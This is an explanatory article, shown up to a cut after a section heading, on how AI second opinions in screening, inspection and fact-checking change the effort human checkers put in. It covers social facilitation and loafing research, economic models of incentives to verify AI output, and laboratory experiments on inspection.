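# How AI second opinions change the effort people put into checking

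## Second opinions, effort, and why company can raise or lower it

In breast cancer screening, a radiologist studies a mammogram (X-ray images of the breasts) and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. In some clinics an AI system now assesses the same images and outputs a score for the chance of cancer, often with marks over suspicious areas. Its output is an AI second opinion, meaning an AI system's assessment of a case that a person also assesses. Auditors, content moderators and programmers work with AI second opinions too. It matters whether such a pairing gets more cases right, and also how hard the person still looks. If the radiologist eases off because the AI is there, the clinic gets less than the two full assessments it pays for. She might instead read more closely because the AI's answer could expose her misses, and the clinic would then gain from her extra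 effort as well as from the AI's assessment.

Much may depend on when the AI's answer reaches the person checking the image. The software can show its score and marks first, so they are there when she opens the case. It can show them beside the image, where she may look at them at once, late, or never, and nobody else knows which. Or it can withhold them until she has committed to a decision, then show her or a colleague whether the two assessments agree. If they differ, the clinic may send the case to arbitration, a further review that settles it.

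Only the arrangement that withholds the answer guarantees an independent judgement, one she records before seeing the other assessment. It also limits how the AI can affect her effort. Marks on the screen change the task itself by drawing her eyes to some regions and away from others. If she has not yet seen any marks, any change in how hard she looks must come from knowing that a second assessment exists. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence for more than a century, mostly when it comes from other people.

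### Measuring effort

Effort means the time, attention and searching that a person puts into a case. It is distinct from accuracy, since a careful reader can still be wrong.

Reading time is easy to record but hard to interpret. A radiologist who takes longer may be checking carefully, or she may be confused by a mark that makes no sense to her. One who takes less time may be skilled or negligent, or the AI may have shown her where to look. Averages can also hide changes, because a radiologist who spends more time on marked images and less on the rest may have the same mean reading time as before.

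Area searched comes closer to what most people mean by looking. Researchers can measure it by tracking people's eyes with a camera, or by blurring the image and letting people sharpen one small square at a time. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a circuit-board inspection experiment, used the blurring method and recorded search time, the share of each board that people uncovered, how much effort they said they made, and the defects they caught. People who checked boards after a robot uncovered nearly the whole board and rated their effort as high, but they found an average of only 3.3 of the five defects that the robot had missed, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. They seem to have moved the square over defects without noticing them, which neither the area uncovered nor their effort ratings revealed.

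Researchers can count the sources a person opens when auditing or fact-checking, or the comments a reviewer writes in code review, but both counts are imperfect measures of effort. A person can open a source without reading it, and an expert who already knows the answer doesn't need to open any. Comment counts include trivial remarks and miss the effort of a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong.

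Employers care about how many errors a person catches, but this number measures effort only indirectly because it also depends on the person's skill, how many errors there were and how hard they were to see. Somebody also has to know the right answers, so researchers and some employers use seeded test cases, which have known answers and are placed unannounced among real cases. Combining seeded cases with a record of the person's search gives a better picture than either alone, because a drop in catches without a drop in search suggests that the person is paying less attention.

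### Social facilitation

Social facilitation is the tendency to work harder or perform better on familiar tasks when others are present or may judge the result. Accounts of it usually start with Norman Triplett, who noticed in the 1890s that cyclists rode faster in competition than alone. He then had children wind fishing reels, sometimes alone and sometimes against another child. Of the 40 children whose results he reported in 1898, he judged that 20 sped up, 10 slowed down and 10 hardly changed. *A replication of Triplett's 'social facilitation experiment'* (McHugh, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a modern reanalysis of those figures found barely any statistical evidence of an effect.

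McHugh and colleagues ran the first direct replication, with 445 Irish schoolchildren. Each child turned a crank as fast as possible four times, twice alone and twice beside another child, and averaged 58.4 seconds alone and 55.0 seconds together. Practice explains some of that gap, since every child took the first turn alone and the last in company. The second turn gives a cleaner comparison because children were randomly assigned to take it either alone or together. Those alone averaged 58.1 seconds, and those together averaged 56.7. The effect was small, but it held up when the researchers adjusted for the order of the turns.

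Company can also make people perform worse. In 1965 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of others raises arousal, which strengthens the dominant response, meaning whatever a person is most likely to do in that situation. This would explain both outcomes, because the dominant response is usually right on simple or well-practised tasks and usually wrong on hard or unfamiliar ones. The rule is harder to apply to screening mammograms. Reading them is a practised skill, but nearly all of them are normal, so the dominant response is presumably "normal". Strengthening that response might get a radiologist through her list faster without helping her find any more cancers.

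Nicholas Cottrell disagreed with Zajonc about the cause. He argued that people learn that good or bad consequences tend to follow when others watch them, and that this expectation of being judged drives them. FORRT's *Social Facilitation* summarizes his view as being that the presence of others is not enough if they aren't watching.

The two explanations are hard to separate because participants in experiments are rarely alone. Seitchik, Brown and Harkins (2016), in *Social Facilitation*, report that in 96 of 241 studies the experimenter sat in the room with the "alone" participant. They also describe a review that began with 313 studies and kept 18 as fair tests of mere presence, of which 11 found an effect. Only four published experiments that measured performance meet their stricter standard, which requires participants to believe that no one could evaluate them even afterwards. All four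 support an effect of mere presence. Comparisons of radiologists working "alone" with radiologists using an AI have the same problem if the radiologists know that researchers are recording them.

The 241 studies come from the standard meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), Bond and Titus's *Social facilitation* (1983), which covers nearly 24,000 participants. It found that the presence of others explained between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the variation in performance in a typical experiment. Company made people faster at simple tasks and slower at complex ones. It reduced accuracy on complex tasks and raised it slightly on simple ones, though that gain might vanish if researchers had published all their null results. *Moving in the presence of others*, a newer pooling of 82 studies of physical tasks, found a general benefit for tasks that depend on strength or stamina, and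 mixed results for tasks that require coordination under pressure to be fast and precise. Careful checking seems closer to the second kind, so the literature gives little reason to expect that company alone will make a checker much more accurate.

Extra effort can even cause wrong answers. Stephen Harkins showed this in 2006 with a puzzle in which people see three words and look for a fourth that links them. For "note", "river" and "blood", the answer is "bank". People who expected the experimenter to evaluate them solved more of the easy puzzles but fewer of the hard ones. Seitchik and colleagues explain that these people worked harder at the obvious strategy of trying close associates of each word. This works on easy puzzles, but on hard ones the close associates keep people from thinking of the more remote answer, which comes to mind more easily when they try less hard.

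### Social loafing

Research on the opposite tendency began with a French agricultural engineer, Max Ringelmann, who had men pull on a rope alone and in groups. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports his figures. One man pulled 63 kilograms on average, three together pulled 160 and eight together pulled 248, which is 49 per cent of eight times the solo average. Some of the loss is mechanical, since eight people do not all pull at the same instant in the same direction. Any remaining loss is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

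To separate loafing from poor coordination, Latane and colleagues asked students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting. On some trials, a student shouted alone but believed others were shouting too, so poor coordination could not reduce the sound. Students reached 82 per cent of their solo level when they thought one other person was shouting, and 74 per cent when they thought five others were. Real pairs reached 66 per cent of capacity, and real groups of six reached 36 per cent. By this measure, loafing accounts for about half of the loss in pairs and two-fifths in groups of six.

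Shouting is very different from reading an X-ray. When people shout, effort and output are nearly the same thing and every voice adds to the total, whereas a second reader adds something only when the first reader is wrong. But people also loaf in mental work. Latane and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people evaluating poems and editorials reported less mental effort when they were among other anonymous evaluators than when they alone were responsible.

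In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies of loafing and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Bond and Titus's range for the presence of others is roughly 0.11 to 0.35 on the same scale, so loafing is, if anything, the larger effect. Karau and Williams explained loafing with what they called the collective effort model. In this model, a person works hard on a group task to the extent that she expects her effort to improve her own performance, her performance to affect the group's result, and that result to bring her something she values. The model multiplies these three expectations, so she has little reason to try if any one of them is close to zero.

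A partner weakens the middle link, especially a capable one. If the AI finds nearly every cancer, the radiologist's own search rarely changes what happens to the patient. This account fits the conditions associated with more loafing: a capable co-worker, contributions that duplicate one another, a task that seems unimportant, and a low chance that anyone will evaluate the individual's share. A good AI second opinion on a routine case meets at least two of these conditions by design.

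### Harkins on evaluation

Working together improves performance on simple tasks in facilitation research but worsens it in loafing research. Harkins argued in 1987 that this apparent contradiction arose because people worked together in different ways in the two kinds of experiment. In a facilitation experiment, each person's output stays separate, so a co-worker raises the chance of evaluation by giving the experimenter someone to compare that person with. In a loafing experiment, pooling each person's output with other people's removes that chance, because nobody can tell who did what.

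His experiments crossed the two factors. Participants worked either alone or alongside another person who was doing the same task independently, and half of each group believed that someone would evaluate their individual performance, while the rest believed that no one could. One task was to think up uses for an object. The other was a vigilance task, in which people watch for an occasional signal, and it is a reasonable proxy for screening. On both tasks, people who expected evaluation did better than those who didn't. People with company also did better than people alone, even when they believed no one could evaluate them, so evaluation was not the only factor that mattered.

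Seitchik and colleagues, including Harkins himself, later noted a weakness in this experiment. It did not hold evaluation constant between the two groups who expected it, because people working beside a co-worker faced the co-worker's judgement as well as the experimenter's. Szymanski, Garczynski and Harkins (2000) followed this up in *The Contribution of the Potential for Evaluation to Coaction Effects* and found that evaluation by both the co-worker and the experimenter produced better performance than evaluation by either alone.

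The meta-analyses fit less well. Bond and Titus found that facilitation was surprisingly unrelated to people's worry about evaluation. *Meta-Analysis of Social Presence Effects on Stroop Task Performance* (Garcia-Marques and Fernandes, 2024) pooled 33 studies of a test in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. An attentive audience helped people ignore the word, but an evaluative audience had no effect. Seitchik and colleagues reply to Bond and Titus that experimenters had manipulated evaluation haphazardly and often left it unclear who would see the results. That explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. The evidence that people slacken when nobody can see their share of the work is stronger than the evidence that evaluation is what improves their performance in company.

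People may not treat an AI system as somebody who can judge them. Sutskova and Ford (2026), in *Social Facilitation of Creative Reflection*, report an experiment in which people did newly learned mental tasks on a video call. The company of either an AI agent or a person improved their accuracy, but when the companion monitored their performance, only a human observer made a difference. If that result holds for professional work, a radiologist will not try harder merely because software is checking her. She might if the software's record of disagreements goes to her head of department, because a person is then judging her.

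### Social compensation

A weak partner can have the opposite effect to a strong one. In *Social loafing and social compensation the effects of expectations of co-worker performance*, Williams and Karau (1991) found support for what they called social compensation: people work harder in a group than alone when they expect their co-workers to do badly and the task matters to them. This follows from the collective effort model, because the group's result depends on one's own work when a partner is likely to fail. There is less evidence for social compensation than for loafing, and at least one later attempt to explain the effect found no strong sign of it.

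This suggests that an AI's reputation affects people's effort as much as its presence does. A radiologist who has watched the AI miss a certain kind of tumour may search for that kind more thoroughly than she would with no AI, and less thoroughly for the kinds it handles well. Her average effort could then stay the same even though she divides it differently.

### Telling loafing from complacency and from a sensible cut in effort

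Loafing and automation complacency can both reduce people's effort when they work with an AI. Automation complacency means checking a machine's output less because you expect it to be right. Loafing depends on whether a person's effort counts and whether anyone can see it, but complacency depends on what the person believes about the machine, so it can occur without a team or shared credit. For example, a night-shift operator who is alone with an alarm system, and who will be blamed for anything it misses, can still stop looking at the dials if the alarm has always worked.

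Someone who has an AI's second opinion may also be right to check less. Suppose that 1,000 mammograms contain six cancers and the AI marks five of them. A radiologist working alone has six cancers to find. If she can see the AI's marks, searching everything unmarked can turn up only one more, and it takes her almost as long as before. Whether she should cut back depends on how much harm missing that one would do. She may well need to keep searching for a cancer, but a programmer could probably check less for a misspelt comment in a computer program.

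Whether it is sensible to cut effort depends on whose interests are counted. A worker who does less because nobody can see her share may be acting reasonably from her own point of view, as the collective effort model roughly implies. But the cut is sensible in the fuller sense only if the clinic, counting missed cancers as well as the radiologist's time, would also have chosen it.

An experiment that could separate these explanations needs to compare people working alone, people with a human partner and people with a machine partner, using a measure of effort that does not depend on accuracy. Both partnered groups should see identical marks and differ only in whether they believe a colleague or an AI made them. If effort drops more with the machine, the cause could still be either complacency or loafing because the partner cannot judge them. The experimenter therefore also has to vary whether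 a supervisor sees each person's own misses and how accurate the partner is.

| If the cause is | Human and machine partners of equal accuracy | A supervisor can see each person's own misses | The partner openly becomes less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social loafing | Effort falls with both, perhaps more with the machine | Effort recovers | Effort rises |
| Automation complacency | Effort falls mainly with the machine | Effort recovers little while trust in the machine lasts | Effort rises late, or too little |
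| A sensible cut | Effort falls equally with both | Little change | Effort rises in line with what checking now adds |

These are pure cases, and a real radiologist could show all of them in one afternoon. Comparisons with people working alone also need care, because anyone's attention may drift when there is almost nothing to find. In the example above, the radiologist with the AI's marks has one cancer left to find, while the radiologist without them has six. A fair design would add people who work alone on images where cancers are as rare as the ones the partner leaves behind.

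Linda Onnasch and a colleague came close to the basic design in 2020, when they had people fill gift bags with cotton balls while working alone, with a human partner and with a robot. According to *Lean back or lean in?*, output did not differ between the conditions, though people tended to report the least effort beside the robot. A count of filled bags would not show whether people's attention had lapsed.

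## Economic models of how carefully a person checks

Economists mostly assume that people adjust their effort rationally. In their models, a person knows how likely an error is and checks only when the expected harm of missing one outweighs the effort of checking. Simple arithmetic shows that an AI second opinion can still lead some of these people to check more and others to check less.

Suppose an inspector glances at an item and is 95 per cent sure that it is clean. An AI system then labels the item "clean" or "faulty", and it is right 80 per cent of the time on clean and faulty items alike. Out of 1,000 such items, 950 are clean and 50 are faulty. The AI labels 760 of the clean items and 10 of the faulty ones "clean", so it agrees with her on 770 items. She is wrong about 10 of those, or 1.3 per cent. It disagrees with her on the other 230, of which 40 are faulty, so her risk of being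 wrong on those is about 17 per cent.

How this affects her effort depends on how much risk she will accept. Without the AI, the risk on every item is 5 per cent, so a hurried inspector who looks closer only when the risk is above 10 per cent would look closer at nothing, while a cautious inspector whose limit is 3 per cent would look closer at all 1,000 items. With the AI, both look closer only at the 230 items on which it disagrees. If a closer look always reveals a fault, both then catch 40 faults, whereas without the AI the hurried inspector would catch none and the cautious one 50.

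Their limits reflect what a missed fault costs them. Checking is worthwhile when the risk multiplied by the harm exceeds the cost of the check, so a 10 per cent limit suits someone for whom a miss is ten times as bad as a check. A 3 per cent limit implies that it is about 33 times as bad. The accuracy of the AI matters too:

| AI accuracy | AI disagrees on | Risk if it agrees | Risk if it disagrees | Hurried inspector checks | Cautious inspector checks |
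|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 5% | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 41% | 3.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 23% | 1.3% | 17% | 23% | 23% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 50% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 5.9% | 0.05% | 84% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

A poor AI changes nobody's behaviour. As the AI improves, the hurried inspector's effort jumps and then declines, while the cautious inspector's only falls. These results assume that the AI is as likely to be right about items that fool the inspector as about other items. If the same faults fool both, the AI's agreement should reassure the inspector less than the table suggests.

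### Rational inattention

These inspectors either check an item or don't. Models of rational inattention, which began with the economist Christopher Sims, also let people choose how closely to look. They assume that people gather information only while it is worth more to them than the attention it takes.

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) applies this idea to someone answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a part is faulty. She gets one point for a correct answer and starts with a probability p that the answer is yes. The model measures her uncertainty by its entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when she is certain and highest when p is 50 per cent. Examining the evidence reduces the entropy, and she loses λ points for each unit of reduction. The value of λ is high when she is rushed or juggling several tasks.

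Looking further is worthwhile only until her confidence reaches c = e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ)). If she starts out at least that sure of either answer, she doesn't look at all. Otherwise she looks until her confidence is c, whatever her starting confidence p, and the effort lowers her payoff by λ[H(p) − H(c)].

The machine in the basic version of the model is accurate but sometimes incomplete. A negative output settles the question, because the answer is then certainly no. A positive output raises the probability of yes from p to some higher value q and leaves the rest to her. If she would do some looking both with and without the machine, its input increases her expected effort when

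(p/q) × [H(q) − H(c)] > H(p) − H(c).

The fraction p/q is the share of cases the machine leaves unresolved, and the bracket after it is how much checking each of those cases then needs. The inequality can hold only if a positive output leaves her less certain than before and checking takes her enough effort. If she would not have checked at all without the machine, any checking she does after a positive output is an increase.

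For example, suppose a part has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty. The machine clears three-quarters of all parts with certainty, and each remaining part has a 40 per cent chance of being faulty. A rushed inspector with λ = 0.5 stops checking once she is 88 per cent confident. She is already 90 per cent sure that each part is sound, so without the machine she passes every part without looking. With the machine, she examines the quarter it did not clear, and her accuracy rises from 90 to 97 per cent.

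An inspector with more time, for whom λ = 0.2, wants to be 99.3 per cent sure. On her own she examines every part. With the machine, she can skip three-quarters of them. Each remaining part takes more work than before, but her total effort falls by about 44 per cent, and her accuracy still improves slightly, from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent.

Boyacı and colleagues proved that the machine never lowers overall accuracy in this model, though it can make one kind of error more common. When the rushed inspector worked alone, she rejected nothing, so she never rejected a sound part. With the machine, she wrongly rejects about 1 per cent of all parts, but the faulty parts she passes fall from 10 per cent of the total to about 2 per cent. According to the abstract of *Human and Machine*, effort rises when people are most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking. A hospital that buys an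 AI to relieve its most overloaded radiologists might therefore find them working harder and detecting more. This effect has a limit, because an inspector who is rushed enough will not check even the parts with a 40 per cent chance of a fault.

The paper's electronic companion covers machines that make mistakes or that people distrust. In that version, effort can also rise when the person was nearly sure the answer was yes and the machine's output points to no.

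### How correct advice can stop a useful investigation

The guarantee about accuracy does not extend to every kind of decision. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, distinguish decision quality, the average payoff of the final action, from the decision maker's net benefit, which is that payoff minus the cost of her investigation. She maximizes her net benefit, but other people may care only about decision quality. Chen and colleagues proved that AI advice never lowers expected decision quality when the world can be in only two states, such as "faulty" and "sound". This holds for any set of actions and payoffs, and for a broad class of investigation costs that includes the entropy cost above.

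With three states, it can fail. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whether to treat each of 1,000 patients. Treatment gains 3 points for each of the 100 who are severely ill and 1 point for each of the 300 at low risk. The remaining 600 have a contraindication, a condition that makes the treatment harmful, and each loses 3 points if treated. An untreated patient scores zero. With no further information, the doctor would treat nobody, because treating everyone would do far more harm than good. But she can run tests, which cost her more the more they reveal.

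Without AI, it is worth her effort to test everyone moderately well. She treats about 86 of the severely ill patients, 133 of the low-risk ones and 9 of those whom treatment harms. The patients gain 364 points in total, and subtracting the equivalent of 244 points for her testing effort leaves her a net benefit of 120.

Now an AI tells her, without error, which patients are severely ill. She treats all 100 of them, for a gain of 300 points. Each of the other 900 patients has a two-in-three chance of a contraindication, and testing them would gain her only 1 point for each low-risk patient she identifies. That is no longer enough to justify testing, so she stops testing and treats none of them. Her net benefit rises from 120 to 300, but the patients' total falls from 364 to 300, a loss of 17.6 per cent.

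The chance of finding a severe case had made the tests worthwhile to the doctor, and the same tests also identified low-risk patients. Once the AI took over the severe cases, the tests were no longer worth it to her, though neither she nor the AI had made a mistake. This is effort crowd-out, in which people gather less information themselves when they are given an AI assessment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured this effect in fact-checking.

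The two-state theorem may not apply to cancer screening, even when the main question is whether a woman has cancer, because many scans can show more than one disease. An AI that detects only one of them resembles the AI in the treatment example. A radiologist who searches a chest scan mainly for lung cancer might also notice an enlarged heart, but if the AI settles the question of cancer, she may not look long enough to see it.

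Advice lowers decision quality only under some conditions. In the model, it never does so if the person only has to put each case in the right category, every category matters equally and information costs follow entropy. When some categories matter more than others, advice can do harm only if there are at least four categories. In an example from Chen and colleagues with three serious categories and one routine one, advice shifts attention towards the routine category and lowers decision quality by only about 0.6 per cent. They also show that making the advice more informative does not reliably help. Whenever some piece of advice does harm, it is possible to construct a series of increasingly informative pieces of advice for which decision quality first falls and then rises.

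### Paying people to look for rare errors

An employee may not care about a missed error as much as her employer does, so the employer has to make checking worth her while. Suppose she values the effort of a check at $1, and checking finds 80 per cent of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, 8 checks in 100 turn up an error, so the reward for each error found has to exceed $12.50. At an error rate of 1 per cent the reward has to exceed $125, and at 0.1 per cent, $1,250.

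Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. A firm might therefore rationally delay adopting a better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

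A large reward for each error found can cost an employer little, but only if he knows when the employee has corrected the AI and whether she was right to. If he pays $1,250 per error and she finds one in every 1,250 checks, he spends a dollar per check on average. If he can see only whether her final answers are correct, he has to pay the $1,250 for each correct answer. The AI would have got nearly all of those right without her, so he pays the bonus on almost every case.

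The cost of motivating an employee to check can rule out checks that are well worth making. If a missed error costs the firm $10,000, then at an error rate of 0.1 per cent each check prevents $8 of losses on average and takes a dollar's worth of effort. But no firm would pay the $1,250 per case needed to motivate the employee to make it. Fining her $1,250 for each missed error would give her the same incentive far more cheaply, but few employees could pay such fines or would accept a job that imposed them.

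More elaborate bonuses do not solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that it affects every payment rule that depends only on whether the submitted answers are correct and never takes money from the worker. With a simple bonus for each correct answer, the minimum expected payment rises tenfold whenever the AI's error rate falls tenfold. For more complicated rules, such as a bonus for high accuracy over a whole batch, the minimum they derive grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls, but still without limit. Their proof also covers random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other workers.

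It helps if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Wharton's summary recommends AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others. In the reward calculation, suppose the overall error rate is 0.1 per cent, but all the errors fall in a recognizable 1 per cent of cases. The error rate among those cases is then 10 per cent, so a reward of just over $12.50 is enough to get them checked, and nobody needs to check the others.

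Employees also differ in how well they check. Someone who finds only 40 per cent of the AI's errors needs twice as much reward to make checking worthwhile as someone who finds 80 per cent. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. In the model, a worker does best by handing over either all of her tasks or none, so two workers with almost the same skill at spotting AI errors can behave completely differently. Access to AI makes some good checkers more valuable to their employer, while some poor checkers hand over too much and become less valuable. This happens even though everyone in the model is rational and knows how good the AI is.

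### Sentinel auditing

Yin and colleagues' proposed solution is to plant errors. On a small, random share of cases, called sentinel tasks, the software deliberately shows the worker a wrong AI answer. The employer knows the right answer to these cases and pays a bonus whenever the worker gives it. With ordinary test cases with known answers, a worker who simply copies a good AI would pass nearly every time.

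If 5 per cent of cases are sentinels, which contain planted errors, and a check finds 80 per cent of errors, each check has a 4 per cent chance of earning the bonus. A bonus of just over $25 then makes it worthwhile to do a check that costs the worker $1, whether the AI's own error rate is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The employer pays about a dollar per case in bonuses, plus the cost of making the sentinels. More generally, the worker increases her effort until the cost of a little more equals what it adds to her expected bonus, so her effort does not depend on the AI's own error rate.

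The scheme requires that the worker cannot tell a sentinel from a real case without doing the check, but knows how common sentinels are and how large the bonus is. The employer needs either control over what the AI displays or a supply of cases that the AI gets wrong. Yin and colleagues also assume that all workers are alike, that the employer knows how effort translates into errors caught, and that full effort catches every error.

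Disguising the sentinels, or planted errors, may be the hardest part, because a worker who learned to recognize them could collect every bonus while ignoring the real errors. Employers can alter the AI's answers, which is easy to do in bulk, but the alterations have to resemble the AI's natural mistakes. Employers can also reuse real mistakes that people corrected in the past, which look authentic, but a very accurate AI makes few mistakes to reuse.

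Yin and colleagues' method combines sentinels with a careful choice of which cases to send to people. They report that it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80 per cent on survey data and 70 per cent on protein data. These figures come from calculations that assume workers respond exactly as the model predicts, so the savings with real workers could differ.

### Choosing a less accurate AI

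Sentinels make errors common enough to be worth looking for, without adding any to the finished work. Using a worse AI is a cruder way to get the same effect. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) worked out when an employer would want to do this.

In one model, an employer needs someone to pick a good project. An AI identifies the best one with a probability that represents its capability, and an employee can also find a good one, with a probability that rises with her effort. If the AI's choice is final whenever it has one, her work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so she works less as the AI improves.

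In one of the paper's simple cases, adding an AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose that the best project is worth 1 to the employer and the one the employee would choose is worth 0.8. With no AI, she works hard enough to find hers every time, so the employer gets 0.8. If he brings in an AI that finds the best project 37.5 per cent of the time, she works less hard and finds hers only 62.5 per cent of the time. The employer then gets 0.69 on average. He gains from the AI only if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time.

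An employer with a mediocre AI therefore has reason to limit its accuracy or not use it. He can also give the employee the final say. She then works harder because her choice counts whenever she has one, though she still eases off somewhat if she likes what the AI would choose. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards choices the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them. All of this applies only if her effort responds strongly to the AI's quality. If it responds weakly, a more accurate AI is always better.

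Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, reach a similar result for an AI that sometimes fails outright. When the AI becomes more proficient, a worker may cut her effort so much that average output falls, because she has done too little in the cases where the AI fails. This happens only when the returns to extra work diminish in a particular way.

Holding back accuracy would be hard to justify in medicine. A clinic that turned down a better cancer detector to keep its radiologists alert would need evidence that keeping them alert would find more cancers than using the better detector. *The Allocation of Decision Authority* is purely theoretical and offers no such evidence, but *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a field experiment that tested a related model on 181 professional recruiters.

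### Beliefs, pride, embarrassment and habit

Most of these models assume that people know how accurate the AI is. Suppose the cautious inspector from the opening example believes that her AI is 80 per cent accurate, but the true figure is 60 per cent. She stops checking the items on which it agrees with her because she thinks the risk of a fault in each is 1.3 per cent. The risk is actually 3.4 per cent, above her own limit, and she misses 20 of the 50 faults. Qi and Wang (2026) modelled such mistakes in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. They found that people who overestimate the AI can withdraw so much effort that a more capable AI lowers the performance of the whole system. When people underestimate it, a more capable AI still helps, but less than it could.

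Pride can replace money in the reward calculation. A radiologist may search hard because she likes being good at her job. If the satisfaction of catching an error is worth $50 to her, a one-dollar check is justified only while the AI is wrong in more than 2.5 per cent of cases. To keep her checking as errors became rarer, her pride in each catch would have to grow. Perhaps it does for some people, since a rare catch is more impressive, but none of these models includes that effect.

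These calculations ignore embarrassment, which depends on who is watching. In the opening example, the AI's disagreement matters only because it is evidence that the inspector's risk is higher, and it would matter just as much if nobody else learned of it. A real inspector might re-examine an item she is sure is clean because a colleague could later ask why she overruled the AI. Or she might accept the AI's answer without looking again, because following it is easier to defend. Embarrassment could therefore raise or lower effort, and economists would need data on real people to say which.

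Habit is harder to include in these models, because most of them treat each case as a fresh choice. Somebody who has made 500 checks and found nothing may stop looking properly without deciding to, and may not start again when her employer replaces the AI with a worse one. She may also complete every step of the check without paying attention, as the people who checked circuit boards after a robot seem to have done. If an employer had paid them for each square they uncovered, they would have shown full effort by that measure and still missed the same defects.

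## Laboratory and online experiments on inspection, fact-checking and content moderation

*Lean back or lean in?* reports an experiment in which students at a Berlin university inspected images of circuit boards by moving a square over them, sometimes passing over defects without noticing them. Twenty-two students worked alone, and 20 checked boards that an industrial robot arm had apparently checked first. Everyone searched the same 320 images in four blocks of 80, which took about 90 minutes. The images contained 96 defects, such as scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Students who worked with the robot saw red marks on 91 of them. The five unmarked defects were all in the last block, so the robot made no mistakes in the first three-quarters of the session.

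The researchers staged the robot's inspection. The students first watched the arm hold a webcam over trays of boards. The arm then continued behind a partition while they worked. Students in the "alone" group knew it was inspecting a different set of boards. Both groups therefore had a robot working nearby, but the "alone" group did not receive its inspection results.

Students who worked with the robot and students who worked alone were alike on every measure of effort. The average student uncovered about nine-tenths of each board. Search time fell from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to about 11 seconds in the last two, at a similar rate in both groups. Afterwards, both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. But of the five defects the robot had missed, students who worked with it found, on average, about one fewer than students who worked alone.

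That gap is less certain than it looks. The researchers report a p-value of 0.029, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time if the robot made no difference. This seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on working with a robot and one on visual inspection, so the students who signed up for the robot may already have differed from the others.

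If the gap is real, it led to few extra missed defects in this task. The robot and a student together found about 94 of the 96 defects, compared with roughly 77 for a student alone. They would have found about 95 if the student had searched as well as someone working alone. A factory would accept missing one more defect to get the robot's help, unless a single missed defect could kill somebody.

### Loafing, complacency or too little to find

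The researchers were looking for social loafing, but their results don't fit it very well. People who loaf put in less effort, but these students still moved the mouse over nearly the whole of every board and felt as responsible as the students who worked alone. Automation complacency seems more likely. After 240 images without a robot error, the students may have stopped expecting one. *Lean back or lean in?* compares them to airline pilots in an earlier study, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong.

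The students who followed the robot may also have lost attention because they had so little to find. They had no unmarked defects to find until the last block, while students who worked alone had 24 in every block. The experiment had no group that followed a human partner and no group that worked alone on boards with very few defects, so it cannot separate these explanations.

In an earlier experiment, which Cymek, the paper's first author, published with Manzey in 2022, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person could see how well the first was doing. When the first made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. People evidently check less after a reliable human too, so a special trust in machines cannot be the only reason they do so.

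People checked less in the chemical task, but not in the circuit-board task. This may be because people could skip a chemical check, whereas the circuit-board students had to uncover each image to see anything and soon did so by routine.

Better evidence for loafing comes from *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), in which people monitored an automated system either alone or in pairs. Those in pairs made fewer cross-checks and found 25 per cent fewer of the system's failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. When they expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. Complacency alone would not explain this improvement, because expecting feedback did not make the automation any less reliable.

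A machine's presence can also affect people when it gives them no answers. In *Social facilitation with social robots?* (2012), Riether, Hegel and colleagues gave 106 people easy and complex tasks, some mental and some physical. Participants worked alone, with another person present or with a robot present. The person and the robot both produced the usual pattern of social facilitation. The circuit-board experiment could not have detected this effect, because students in both groups knew the robot was working on the other side of the partition. It is also unclear how far the effect extends to software with no body.

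*Idle Minds* (Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues, 2025) reports several experiments on teams of people and AI systems. The AI's effect on loafing varied with how strongly people perceived its presence and how confident they were in their own knowledge. An AI score in the corner of a screen might therefore produce less loafing, or less facilitation, than a machine that people can see and hear.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

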